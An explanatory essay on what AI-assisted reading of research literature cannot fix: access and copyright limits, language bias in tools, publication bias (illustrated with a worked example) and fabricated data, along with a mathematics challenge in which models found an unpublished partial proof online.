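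Some of Zhao's other points are weaker. Zhao points out that Thorp represents an expensive journal, which is a reason to look closely at Thorp's argument but doesn't make it wrong. Zhao also notes that OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text in 2023 because it was inaccurate. This is a good reason not to accuse students based on such a detector, but it has little bearing on tools that look for duplicated images or references to papers that don't exist, because an editor can check those results directly.

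### What lower prices don't reach

A model can read only what someone is able and allowed to give it. Flemyng and colleagues remind review teams that copyright, licensing, confidentiality and data protection still apply when a model does the reading. Some laws make an exception for research. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, for instance, lets research organisations mine the text of works they have lawful access to. This helps a university with a good library, but it doesn't give a poorer one access to journals it can't afford, so cheap reading may widen the gap between them.

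Flemyng and colleagues warn that developers may have trained and tested an AI tool only on English or open-access papers. If so, its published accuracy may not apply to a review that includes trials reported in Chinese or Portuguese. Much of the older literature exists only on paper or as poor scans. A team that reads "everything" will usually leave it out without knowing what it contains.

Some results never reach the literature. Suppose 100 teams test a treatment that does nothing, and five get a statistically significant result by chance. If all five publish, but only 19 of the other 95 do, 21% of the 24 published studies will be significant. A model that extracts every number correctly will still get 21%, when the true figure across all 100 studies is 5%. Reading more papers can't correct this, because the other 76 studies were never published. In medicine, registers of planned trials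 help by showing that a study took place, but most fields have nothing similar.

Some work that hasn't been published in journals can still be found online. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI systems a challenge called First Proof, using problems they had solved but not yet published. A partial proof of one soon turned up in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's personal website. Hairer had set that problem and had overlooked the partial proof. Models that search the web can find material like this, which a corpus of journal articles wouldn't contain. They still can't find the corrections that Castillo-Ramirez describes, which experts know but have never written down.

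Finally, reading a paper can't establish that its data are sound. Someone who invents measurements for 200 patients can calculate the averages and p-values from them correctly, describe a standard method and cite real papers. The numbers in the article will then all be consistent. A model may flag results that look too regular, or a clinic that seems too small to have recruited so many people, but someone has to ask for the original records to find out whether the patients existed.
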